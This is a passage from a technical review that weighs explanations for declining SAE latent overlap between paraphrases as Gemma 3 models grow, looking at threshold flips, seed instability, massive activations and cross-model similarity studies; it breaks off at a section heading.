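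The growth figure also depends on the settings. When L0 varied across the dictionaries, the number of influential latents reached 28,801, almost 88 times the starting value. Sarkar and Deka report conflicting results for the threshold. In one check, lowering it to 0.3 times its original value raised growth to 12-fold, but in another, growth stayed between 4.0-fold and 4.7-fold even with the threshold at a quarter of its original value.

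Sarkar and Deka also claim that the number of influential directions does not grow with model size, which, if true, would count against finer features in larger models. They report 328 influential latents in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using a dictionary of 16,384 latents for each. But they acknowledge that the counts had to be equal, because they set each model's threshold so that exactly the top 2% of latents, or 328, would exceed it. They rely instead on the similar distributions of influence in the two models, since applying the 9B model's threshold to the 2B model gave 336 latents. This shows that the two thresholds fall at nearly the same place in the 2B model's ranking, but not how many influential features either model has. Measuring that would require dictionaries of several widths for the 9B model, and they tested only one.

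## How reliably a dictionary responds to a reworded sentence

An SAE can activate different latents on two sentences even when their activation vectors are almost identical, so part of the difference between paraphrases is measurement error. This error could explain Karne's result only if it grew with model size. If every model lost 15% of the latents that two paraphrases should share, all five overlaps would be too low, but the error wouldn't make them decline from one model to the next.

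Errors would have to become much more common in larger models to explain, on their own, why English paraphrases share about 39 of 50 latents in the 270M model but 32 in the 27B model. If 5% of the latents that should be shared went missing in the smallest model, about 22% would have to go missing in the largest.

### Latents near the cutoff

Huang and colleagues compare a sentence about ad blockers with a paraphrase, using a TopK SAE ($k = 128$) for GPT-2. One latent ranked 128th on the original, 0.018 above the cutoff. On the paraphrase it ranked 134th, so the SAE dropped it. The example shows how easily the selection changes, but it doesn't show that an active latent was lost, because latents ranked this low often have negative scores, which the SAE sets to zero anyway.

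An invented example with $k = 5$ shows what such flips do to the overlap.

| Latent | Score on the first sentence | Score on the second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.00 | 9.10 |
| B | 7.50 | 7.40 |
| C | 6.00 | 6.10 |
| D | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| E | 3.05 | 2.98 |
| F | 3.00 | 3.04 |
| G | 2.95 | 3.06 |

The first sentence activates A, B, C, D and E, and the second activates A, B, C, F and G. They share three of seven latents, a Jaccard overlap of 0.43, although no score has changed by more than 0.11. With 50 latents per sentence, five such replacements lower the overlap from 1 to 0.82.

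Under JumpReLU, the result depends on the thresholds. If all seven latents had a threshold of 2.5, all would be active on both sentences and the overlap would be 1. If the threshold were 3.02, the same latents would flip as under TopK.

Huang and colleagues used 148 pairs of paraphrases to check how often latents fall below their thresholds in a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They grouped the active latents by margin, the distance between a latent's score and its threshold.

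| Margin on the original | Share of active latents | Inactive on the paraphrase | Mean margin, original | Mean margin, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 10% | 62% | 0.10 | −0.34 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 15% | 48% | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 to 1.4 | 25% | 29% | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| 1.4 to 3.1 | 25% | 11% | 2.13 | 1.68 |
| 3.1 to 7.6 | 15% | 4% | 4.70 | 3.95 |
| Above 7.6 | 10% | 2% | 16.46 | 15.50 |

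In each of the first four rows, the average score fell by about 0.4. Latents near their thresholds therefore didn't change more than the others, but a smaller drop could turn them off. Some decline is inevitable because the test includes only latents that were active on the original sentence.

Overall, about 24% of the latents were inactive on the paraphrase. More than half of these losses came from the quarter of latents with the smallest margins. Some of these may reflect a real but faint difference in meaning rather than an error, since that would also produce small margins. About 15% of the losses came from latents with margins above 1.4, which are harder to attribute to the threshold.

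The way an SAE is trained also affects how many latents stay active when a sentence is reworded. Huang and colleagues added a training penalty that encourages the latents active on a sentence to rank above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. In GPT-2, the share of rare latents that stayed active on new paraphrases rose from 47% to 56%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Two similarly accurate dictionaries for the same model can therefore respond differently to paraphrases. The penalty made no clear difference in Gemma 2 9B.

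Nobody seems to have measured cutoff flips across several sizes of one model family. The results from Huang and colleagues give no sign that larger models are worse. With $k = 64$, rare latents survived a paraphrase about 59% of the time in GPT-2, 65% to 67% of the time in the much larger Gemma 2 9B, and at least 93% of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is also larger than GPT-2. But these models come from three different families, so size may not explain the differences.

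### Missing examples of the same concept

It can be unclear whether a latent should stay active on a paraphrase. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) reduced this uncertainty in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by testing each latent on new examples of what it responds to. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. If the latent responds to watermelons, the new texts would also mention watermelons.

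Most latents were active on most of the new texts, but some with clear interpretations missed many of them. Of 1,347 such latents in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts don't explain these misses. Human judges, who didn't know which texts were which, rated 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the latent's usual examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the latent.

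In Tian and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs, the average latent became less reliable as dictionaries grew from about 65,000 latents to a million, perhaps partly because of absorption. Huang and colleagues found almost no effect of width in their TopK SAEs. Karne's five dictionaries all had 65,536 latents, which is relatively wide for the smallest model because its activation vectors are much shorter. If the error depends on relative width, it should be worst in the smallest model, which is the opposite of what would explain the decline.

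### Small edits and added context

The active latents can also change because of the model, even when the meaning stays the same. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, applied six kinds of change to 1,000 prompts and recorded the active latents in 27 SAEs for eight models. For each prompt, they measured a phrase that stayed the same in every version. The examples below are all changes to "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater."

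| Change | Example | Jaccard overlap | Latents lost | Latents that are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about an office window comes first | 0.38 | 47% | 46% |
| Distracting context | A note about bicycles comes first | 0.36 | 49% | 49% |
| Added instruction | A request to restate and answer comes first | 0.39 | 45% | 45% |
| Format label | "Prompt:" comes first | 0.38 | 48% | 50% |
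| Punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 0.69 | 19% | 20% |
| Word substitution | "Olivia" instead of "Maya" | 0.78 | 13% | 13% |

The percentages of lost latents are shares of those active on the original, and the percentages of new latents are shares of those active on the changed version. On average, inserting punctuation altered more latents than replacing a word, even though a stray comma adds no meaning and a new name changes who bought the tickets, so Jaccard overlap is evidently a poor measure of changes in meaning. The figures are also not directly comparable with Karne's, because ten of the 27 SAEs use an ordinary ReLU, under which even tiny positive values count as active.

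Random flips can't explain most of the large changes. For each prompt and kind of change, Mei and Ma selected up to 20 latents that had moved a lot and in a consistent direction. On versions not used for the selection, these latents moved in the same direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for latents chosen at random from the same pool. When Mei and Ma prevented Pythia-70M from using the added context while processing the rest of the prompt, the selected latents' response fell to 5–10% of its original size. The SAE was therefore mostly registering real changes in the activation vectors, though these changes were related to context and presentation. This fits the finer-wording explanation better than instability.

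The 27 SAEs include some for Gemma 3 270M, 1B and 4B, but the table averages the overlaps over all 27. Separate figures for the three sizes would also be hard to interpret, because the dictionaries for the two smaller models have 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 20, while those for the 4B model have 65,536 latents and an L0 of 53 to 60. It is therefore still unknown whether larger models react more strongly to a comma or a label.

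### Disagreement between random seeds

SAE training starts from random weights set by a seed. If latents corresponded exactly to a model's features, two SAEs that differed only in their seeds should learn the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that the dictionaries differ. They paired each latent with its best counterpart in the other SAE and called it shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared for Pythia-160M, and 30% of the 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

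Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in other runs. About 52% of the latents appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% appeared in at most 5% of them. For JumpReLU SAEs with a similar number of active latents, the figures were 62% and 3%. Longer training made the TopK SAEs more stable only up to a point, and about 8% of their latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

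The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Automatically generated explanations mentioned a substring for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones. Paraphrases change these surface details, so some of the latents that separate them probably wouldn't have appeared with another seed. Removing the unstable latents had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions, but they aren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs lie in much the same region of the activation space, which each SAE divides up differently.

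Latents for fine distinctions may be more reproducible than this suggests. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more stable. They had expected the opposite, because an SAE could divide a crowded region in many ways. Latents for closely related meanings probably have similar directions, and if so, they would be among the stable ones.

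The same dictionary processes both paraphrases, so seed disagreement doesn't directly lower their overlap. However, the overlap could be different if another seed had produced the dictionary. Karne used only one dictionary per layer, but the GPT-2 results from Huang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this variation. Across five SAEs with different seeds, the survival rate of rare latents had a standard deviation of about 0.04. If all latents varied this much, a Jaccard overlap would vary by 0.04 to 0.05 between dictionaries, and by 0.02 to 0.03 once averaged over three or four layers. The averaged variation is far less than the English decline of 0.152, but about the same as the decline of 0.021 from 4B to 27B.

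More is known about how seed disagreement changes with model size than about the other errors. The table combines results from Lim and colleagues and from Delisle and Tan's *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The two sets of percentages aren't comparable, because Lim and colleagues required a match in two other runs, while Delisle and Tan averaged over pairs of runs.

| Study | Model | Dictionary width | Latents that recur |
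|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 12,288 | 67% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-410M | 16,384 | 56% |
| Delisle and Tan | Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 47% |
| Delisle and Tan | Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 49% |
| Delisle and Tan | Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 63% |
| Delisle and Tan | Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 62% |
| Delisle and Tan | Gemma 2 2B | 9,216 | 58% |
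| Delisle and Tan | Gemma 2 9B | 14,336 | 58% |

Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds doesn't consistently fall as models grow. It may be low for Pythia-410M only because that model's SAEs got half as much training as those for the two smaller models. Paulo and Belrose did find more agreement in smaller models, so the evidence is mixed. But all three studies generally gave larger models wider dictionaries, and Paulo and Belrose found that widening the dictionary for a single model reduces agreement. At Karne's fixed width, SAEs with different seeds could well disagree most in the smallest Gemma model. This is a guess, because nobody has trained several SAEs per model at one width across the Gemma 3 family.

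### Massive activations

Many language models produce activation vectors in which a few entries are enormous, usually at the first token and sometimes at others. These massive activations play a useful role in the model, but they distort two common measures of an SAE's quality. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounted for 70% of the variance in the activation vectors of Gemma 2 9B and 99.9% in those of Qwen-2.5-7B.

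An SAE can therefore get an excellent reconstruction score by rebuilding one direction well. If that direction accounts for a fraction $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{total unexplained}}{1 - w}$$

Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside this direction unexplained. Across the SAEs they tested from Gemma Scope 2, the collection Karne used, the error outside this direction was a median of 2.1 times the reported error. If this ratio changes with model size, dictionaries with equal reconstruction scores may not capture sentence content equally well.

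The second distortion affects ablation. An SAE can rebuild a vector such as $(6, 0)$ from two latents with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with strength 5, because their second components cancel:

$$5\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 5\,(0.6,\ -0.8) = (3,\ 4) + (3,\ -4) = (6,\ 0)$$

Removing the first latent leaves $(3, -4)$, which loses half of the original vector and adds a second component it didn't have. This change can make the latent look important even though it represents nothing in particular. Many other pairs of directions would work equally well, and SAEs trained with different seeds learn different pairs.

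In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much ablating each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. When they removed the dominant direction before training the SAEs, at least 73% of the top 50 recurred across seeds in every affected model. Agreement across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain little of the overall disagreement between seeds.

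The Gemma 2 models were much less affected. In the 2B model, 87% of the top 50 recurred, as did 92% in the 9B model. The dominant direction's share of the variance did not rise steadily with model size. It was 93% in Pythia-160M and 96% in both Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, but it fell from 78% in the 2B Gemma model to 70% in the 9B model.

Massive activations could still affect Karne's overlaps if they occur at the final full stop. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B helped rebuild the dominant direction. Unrelated sentences would then share many latents because their last tokens contained the same large component. If this happened more in the smallest Gemma model than in the largest, both the paraphrase overlap and the random baseline would fall as model size increased, as they do in Karne's data.

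In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7% without the first token, so in some models other tokens have massive activations too. It is an open question whether the final full stop is one of them in the five Gemma 3 models. Comparing the lengths of the activation vectors at the full stop and at ordinary words in each model would answer this.

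## Comparisons of models of different sizes

Karne's overlaps depend on a separate SAE dictionary for each model, so errors in the dictionaries can affect them. Other researchers have compared models of different sizes without SAEs, by looking at single neurons, at what a model would learn from a text, or at distances between activation vectors. If these methods gave the same result, it would be more plausible that larger models learn finer features. But most of these studies compare texts that differ far more than "seat" and "cram in" do.

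### Single neurons in the Pythia models

A neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes to update an activation vector. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) asked how many neurons a classifier needs to detect a feature, and whether this number changes with model size. They studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 features, such as a text's programming language, a word's part of speech or a person's occupation. For each feature, they trained classifiers on the neurons of a single layer, reducing the number of neurons a classifier could use from 256 to 1. If one neuron works about as well as 256, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for that feature.

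On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the trend depended on the kind of feature.

| Kind of feature | What happens as models grow |
|---|---|
| Programming languages, facts about people | Fewer neurons are enough |
| Parts of speech, compound words | Little changes |
| Some of the simplest properties of the text | The smallest models seem to need the fewest neurons |

Gurnee and colleagues explain the first two rows with the quantization model. Even the smallest model has learned common features such as parts of speech, so these features look alike at every size, while facts about people get their own neurons only in larger models. They suggest that other features become harder to detect with one neuron as models grow because the features split. A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations,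 constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet, so that no single neuron detects capitals in general.

This is close to Karne's suggestion, but the capitals example only illustrates what a larger model might do. Superposition could produce the same result, because a single neuron is also a poor detector of words in capitals if several neurons represent them jointly. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the two cases differ in which neurons are active together. After a split, each word in capitals should activate only the neuron for its own kind.

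Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much a model depends on one neuron for French text. Setting the neuron to zero raised the loss on French by 8% in the 70M model and by 0.2% in the 6.9B model. The effect is 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, so it shrank roughly in proportion to each neuron's share of the network. The larger model may use several narrower neurons for French, or it may have many neurons that all represent "this is French". Redundancy seems at least as likely, because they recorded these neurons on every token to avoid mistaking a neuron for French nouns for one that covers the whole language.

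Two neurons in the 6.9B model are sensitive to a difference in wording that can separate paraphrases. One was active on most verbs but not on passive ones, and the other was active on all passive verbs and some neighbouring words. These neurons would respond differently to "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge" and "The new bridge was constructed by Wonderworks Ltd.", which report the same fact. Gurnee and colleagues describe the two neurons only in the 6.9B model, so it is unclear whether smaller models have similar ones.

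Other neurons were always active on sentence-ending punctuation and made most capitalised words more likely to come next. A signal like this could plausibly produce the latents that unrelated sentences share in Karne's data.

Classifiers of this kind can only look for features that someone has labeled. If a large model divides a property more finely than the labels do, a classifier for the broad property will perform worse and won't reveal what the narrower features are. Gurnee and colleagues mention this as a reason one set of labels may not suit models of very different sizes.

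### Matching latents between two models

Dictionaries don't need labels, so a more direct test would match a small model's latents with a large model's. If larger models have finer features, one latent in the small model should often correspond to several narrower latents in the large model.

Latents from models of different sizes can't be matched by comparing their directions directly, because the models' activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Paulo and Belrose could make this comparison because both of their SAEs were trained on the same model. One solution is model stitching, used in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), which learns a map from one model's vectors to the other's. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a single dictionary for several models. Another option is to ignore directions and match latents that are active on the same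 texts.

Whatever the method, a low match rate is weak evidence by itself that models of different sizes learn different features. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random seeds shared 30% of their latents, so the match rate between sizes has to be lower than the match rate between seeds. Pairing latents one to one would also hide cases where a broad feature splits into finer ones. If a broad latent in the smaller model corresponds to three narrow ones in the larger model, only one of the three is matched, and the other two look like entirely new features.

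### The same content in another language or format

A model learns from a text by adjusting its parameters in the direction that makes the text more probable, called the gradient. If two texts have similar gradients, training on either has much the same effect. Kazdan and colleagues used gradients to test whether models treat two versions of a text as equivalent.

They took 1,000 English web texts, cut to at most 2,000 tokens, and made altered copies of each. Some copies were machine translations into Chinese, French or German. Others had 5% of their characters replaced at random, 5% of their words deleted or every other letter capitalised. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of each original and its copies, and used pairs of unrelated English texts as a baseline.

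In weaker models, several kinds of altered copy were no closer to the original than an unrelated English text. The gradient mostly reflected the text's language or capitalisation. In more capable models, the altered copies were consistently closer than unrelated texts. The same separation developed during training, and larger models reached it in fewer steps.

Kazdan and colleagues describe a text's gradient as a sum of three parts:

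$$g(x) = \mu + \delta_z + \xi_x$$

Here $\mu$ is common to all texts, $\delta_z$ depends on the meaning $z$, and $\xi_x$ depends on the particular wording, language and format. If the last part is unrelated in two versions of a text, then, once $\mu$ is subtracted, their similarity is approximately

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \delta_z \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \delta_z \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \xi_x \rVert^2}$$

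On this account, $\rho$ rises as models improve, so meaning makes up a larger share of the gradient. That counts against degraded understanding as an explanation of Karne's result. It is still compatible with finer features of meaning, because $\delta_z$ can grow and become more detailed at the same time. A model could treat a text and its German translation as nearly equivalent and still represent the difference between "seat" and "cram in" in both languages.

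The experiment is too coarse to detect such differences. Deleting 5% of the words sometimes deletes a "not", but the copy still counts as having the same meaning. The gradient averages over the whole text, so one word in a long document has little influence. Also, none of the copies was an ordinary paraphrase.

Other work has looked for shared content inside the activation vectors. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced language-independent steps of reasoning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Yuan and Su (2026) cite this result in *Beyond Language* and ask whether models also represent the same reasoning similarly in prose, code and mathematical notation. They wrote three examples of each of 18 concepts. One concept is the step from a rule and its condition to its consequence, such as concluding that the ground is wet because it is raining and rain always wets the ground. Each example came in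 six forms, for a total of 324 texts: English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list.

Yuan and Su analysed the last token's vectors with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two tables of distances between the same inputs. Suppose one model puts sentences A and B at distance 1, A and C at 4, and B and C at 5, while another has distances of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. The rank correlation between the tables is 1 because the distances are in the same order. Yuan and Su correlated each model's distances with an idealised table that had 0 for two texts on the same concept and 1 for all other pairs. They also used a second idealised table, with 0 for two texts of the same form and 1 for all other pairs.

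The two correlations have different maxima, because a varied list of distances can't match a table of zeros and ones perfectly. If a fraction $p$ of the pairs are marked 0, the highest possible rank correlation is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

Among pairs of texts, 5.3% share a concept and 16.4% share a form, so the highest possible correlations are about 0.39 for concept and 0.64 for form. The table gives each correlation as a percentage of its maximum.

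| Model | Layers | Concept | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | 48 | 0.100 (26%) | 0.430 (67%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 0.126 (33%) | 0.501 (78%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.150 (39%) | 0.485 (76%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 0.200 (52%) | 0.529 (82%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.165 (43%) | 0.525 (82%) |

Form matters more than concepts in all five models, though the gap is smaller than the raw correlations suggest. Concepts matter more in the larger models, but the increase doesn't strictly follow size, since Mistral-7B scores well above the slightly larger Llama. Only the two Qwen models belong to the same family. From the smaller to the larger, the concept correlation rises from 0.126 to 0.150 and the form correlation falls slightly, but this is a small change from a single comparison.

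The concept figures come from each model's best layer, and a model with more layers has more chances of a high score. Layer count can't explain the increase here, because GPT-2 XL has the most layers and the lowest score.

Yuan and Su also found the ten directions along which the concepts, averaged over all forms, differed most. Along those directions alone, the concept correlation was 0.317 in GPT-2 XL and between 0.357 and 0.368 in the other four models, close to the maximum of 0.39. So even the 3B model has directions that group these concepts almost perfectly. In the larger models, such directions probably account for more of the total distance between texts. But Yuan and Su chose the directions using the same 18 concepts, which favours a high score in every model.

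These concepts are much broader than the meaning of a sentence. An inference about rain and an inference about something else count as the same concept if both have the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". A model that separated the three examples of a concept more sharply would get a lower score. Like the gradients, this result shows that larger models are better at recognising broadly similar content, but it does not show how they treat two wordings of one English sentence.

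### Do larger models become more alike?

If there is one set of useful distinctions and larger models learn more of it, the models' representations should become more alike as they grow. Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that networks trained on different data, even one on images and another on text, converge on a shared representation of the world.

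Part of the evidence came from measures that increase with model size even when nothing else changes, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. A popular example is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same structure. One would expect it to be 0 for unrelated sets, but Gröger and colleagues proved that it also depends on $d$, the number of entries in each vector, and $n$, the number of inputs. For purely random vectors its usual estimate comes out at roughly

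$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated sets of random vectors score about 0.33 when the vectors have 500 entries and 0.80 when they have 4,000. Real activation vectors are less random, so the effect is usually smaller, but wider models still get higher scores because of it.

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with six layers each give 36 comparisons, and two with 32 layers each give 1,024, so the best match will tend to be higher by chance for the deeper pair.

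Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They randomly re-paired the inputs between the two models and recomputed the similarity many times. They set a similarity to 0 unless it exceeded nearly all of the shuffled ones, and rescaled the rest so that perfect agreement stayed at 1. When they reported the highest similarity among many layer pairs, they also took the highest among those pairs for each shuffle. The correction follows the same idea as the normalised overlap $(P-R)/(1-R)$ for Karne's data, but uses a strict threshold instead of the average baseline.

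After this correction, the growth of CKA and similar measures with model size largely disappeared. Agreement about nearest neighbours remained, and a follow-up, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), found that it still grew with model size. Nearest-neighbour agreement counts how many of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Chance has little effect on it, since unrelated models would share only a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of the neighbours, which is 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items. The correction removed agreement about the actual distances between neighbours. Larger vision and language models therefore increasingly match in which items are closest to each other, but not in how close they are.

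This is weak evidence about paraphrases, because Gröger and colleagues compared images with text, and much of the difference between two wordings has no counterpart in an image. Their correction is more relevant here than their conclusion. For example, Yuan and Su report that CKA between versions of a text in different languages rises from 0.75 in GPT-2 XL to 0.84 in Qwen2.5-7B. They had only 54 texts in each form, and the vectors have between 1,600 and 4,096 entries, so some of the rise may come from the width of the vectors. Their concept correlations don't have this problem, because the correlation with a shuffled table averages zero at any width.

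### Broad agreement and local disagreement

Two models can agree that sentences about buses belong together but disagree about which of those sentences are most alike. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of agreement in 16 models, from the early BERT and GPT-2 models to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They used RSA to compare the distances between 10,000 sentences from the web, and found an average correlation of about 0.53 between two models. The correlation fell to 0.31 when they counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's 2,000 nearest neighbours, and to about 0.10 when they counted only the 50 nearest.

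The lowest correlation, 0.10, exaggerates the disagreement because it includes pairs of sentences that were neighbours in *either* model. If two models were completely unrelated, nearly every selected pair would be close together in one and at an arbitrary distance in the other. The correlation would then be about −0.6 instead of 0, assuming that nearest neighbours also have the shortest distances overall, so 0.10 is well above the value for unrelated models. But agreement was also much lower among nearby sentences when Wu and Khosla used weights that decrease smoothly with the distance in both models, which removes this bias. Some of the remaining drop is inevitable, since small errors change the order more when all the distances are similar.

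Models evidently differ most in their finer distinctions. This could be because larger models make fine distinctions that smaller ones lack, or because each family makes its own, regardless of size. Wu and Khosla averaged over pairs of models and gave no separate results for size, so we can't tell from their published data which explanation is right. Their results are compatible with those of Gröger and colleagues, who found that agreement about neighbours grows with size, because such agreement can grow and still be lower than agreement about the overall layout.

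### Distances and the next word

In theory, a model gains from separating two wordings only if different text tends to follow them. Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, tested a related idea on seven Pythia models and three models from other families. In its last step, a model scores every possible next token by multiplying its final activation vector by a matrix called the unembedding. Xu checked whether distances between vectors in a layer correspond to distances along the directions this matrix uses to compute the scores, and whether that correspondence is closer than for the same number of random directions.

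Xu found that distances between texts reflected the next token, with an effect of 9 to 24 standard deviations in each model's best layer. Models whose vectors had at most 1,024 entries lost this relationship during training, while the larger ones kept it. If distances in a larger model reflect the next token more closely, they should separate wordings with different continuations more clearly and bring those with the same continuations closer together. Xu's result is the best support from model comparisons for the theoretical prediction, but it is indirect because Xu measured distances between texts in general, not paraphrases.

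Xu has since revised the paper under a new title, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, and the new version gives a reason for caution when comparing distances. The choice of the next token depends mostly on small differences in score between the few most plausible candidates, so a change along a direction that hardly affects the scores overall can still have a large effect on the prediction. Two paraphrases may therefore be very close together in a model that still uses the difference between them effectively.

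*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how well the distances between the tokens of a prompt fit a tree, like a family tree in which close relatives share a recent branch. It found that the number of parameters alone was a weak predictor of the fit. In one series of mathematical models, the 7B version was less tree-like in every subject tested. Distances might become more tree-like with size if larger models divided broad categories into ever narrower ones. However, the test compares tokens within a prompt, not categories of meaning, so the results are only weak evidence against such a growing hierarchy of features.

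Differences in training can also look like effects of size. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that common measures of a model's geometry mainly reflect settings such as the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each update), and that none reliably predicts performance. If a developer chooses different settings for different sizes, even a comparison within one model family mixes the effects of size and settings.

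A single unusual model can also distort a trend. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey et al., 2023) used CKA to compare the Pythia models. The early layers were very similar from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, perhaps because they all assemble tokens into words and phrases. But the middle layers of the 2.8B model were unlike those of every other Pythia model with at least 1 billion parameters. This difference was not apparent from the family's benchmark results, although the 2.8B model's design does differ from the others' in some details. Karne has only five models, and more than half of the decline in English occurs between the first two. If either of those is unusual for a reason other than its size, the trend could look very different.

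### Ordinary paraphrases

Only three of these comparisons used ordinary paraphrases, and none tested several sizes of one modern family.

Wu and Khosla had a language model write 50 rewordings of each of 150 sentences, all keeping the sentence's basic meaning. The distances between the rewordings' activation vectors therefore reflect differences of wording and perhaps slight differences of meaning. Within these groups, two models' distances had an average correlation of 0.50, about the same as among the 150 original sentences (0.48). Rewordings that are close together in one model thus tend to be close together in another, so the differences between their vectors can't be mere noise that varies from model to model.

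The agreement may still reflect the words in the sentences more than their meaning, because Wu and Khosla averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each sentence, which preserves a lot of information about individual words. They also gave one model the original sentences and the other model altered versions, and measured how much the agreement fell.

| Change in one of the two models | Correlation before | Correlation after |
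|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased sentences | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| The same words in random order | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Only the content words, in random order | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| "Nobody is riding the bicycle" becomes "A person is riding the bicycle" | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| "The president advised the doctor" becomes "The doctor advised the president" | – | Almost unchanged |

Paraphrasing had a small effect and scrambling the words had a large one, so the agreement doesn't depend on vocabulary alone. But swapping the president and the doctor made almost no difference, though it changes the meaning more than most paraphrases do. A method that doesn't detect who advised whom could easily fail to detect the difference between "seat" and "cram in", so the small effect of paraphrasing doesn't mean that the models don't represent fine distinctions.

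An early study, *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea, 2022), compares two sizes of BERT, an older Google model that reads a text in both directions at once. It uses pairs of short paraphrases from a database that records which words in one phrase correspond to which words in the other. For example, two phrases might both contain "the", but in places that don't correspond.

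BERT base and BERT large differed most on words of this kind, most of them function words such as "the" and "of". The larger model gave the two occurrences of a word much less similar vectors. It apparently relied less on the word's identity and more on its role in the phrase. The larger model also produced a new group of corresponding words with a low similarity, around 0.2. Both changes would make paraphrases look less alike, as in Karne's data, and the first is probably a finer grammatical distinction.

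But this is only one pair of models, and Burdick and colleagues didn't correct for the general level of similarity in each model. If all words have less similar vectors in BERT large, part of the change has nothing to do with paraphrases. The same correction made a large difference to Karne's overlaps.

Similarity can vary widely even among close synonyms. In BERT base, it was 0.96 for "garbage" and "trash" but only 0.52 for "fervor" and "enthusiasm", although people had given both pairs of one-word paraphrases the highest possible rating. An average over a few dozen pairs could therefore shift noticeably depending on which pairs are chosen, though with a fixed set like Karne's, every model is at least tested on the same pairs.

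Dasgupta and colleagues had far more material, with 20 rewordings of each of 1,400 prompts. They replaced the meaning-tracking part of the vector with the same part from another prompt, which was either a paraphrase or a prompt with a different meaning. If larger models distinguished meaning from wording more sharply, the ratio of the different-meaning swap's effect on the prediction to the paraphrase swap's effect should rise with model size. The ratio is 8.7 for the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, and 8.2 for the largest, with 16 billion. The other seven are between 8.5 and 9.9, with no sign of a trend.

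That is weak evidence against a steady gain with size. Each of the nine models comes from a different family, and seven have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. None has fewer than 4 billion, and most of the decline that Karne found in English occurs below that size.

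## What models do when a sentence is reworded

If the degraded-understanding explanation is right, larger models should be worse than smaller ones at recognising paraphrases and should change their answers more often when a question is reworded. Most of the evidence from the Gemma 3 family suggests the opposite.

### Gemma 3 models of different sizes

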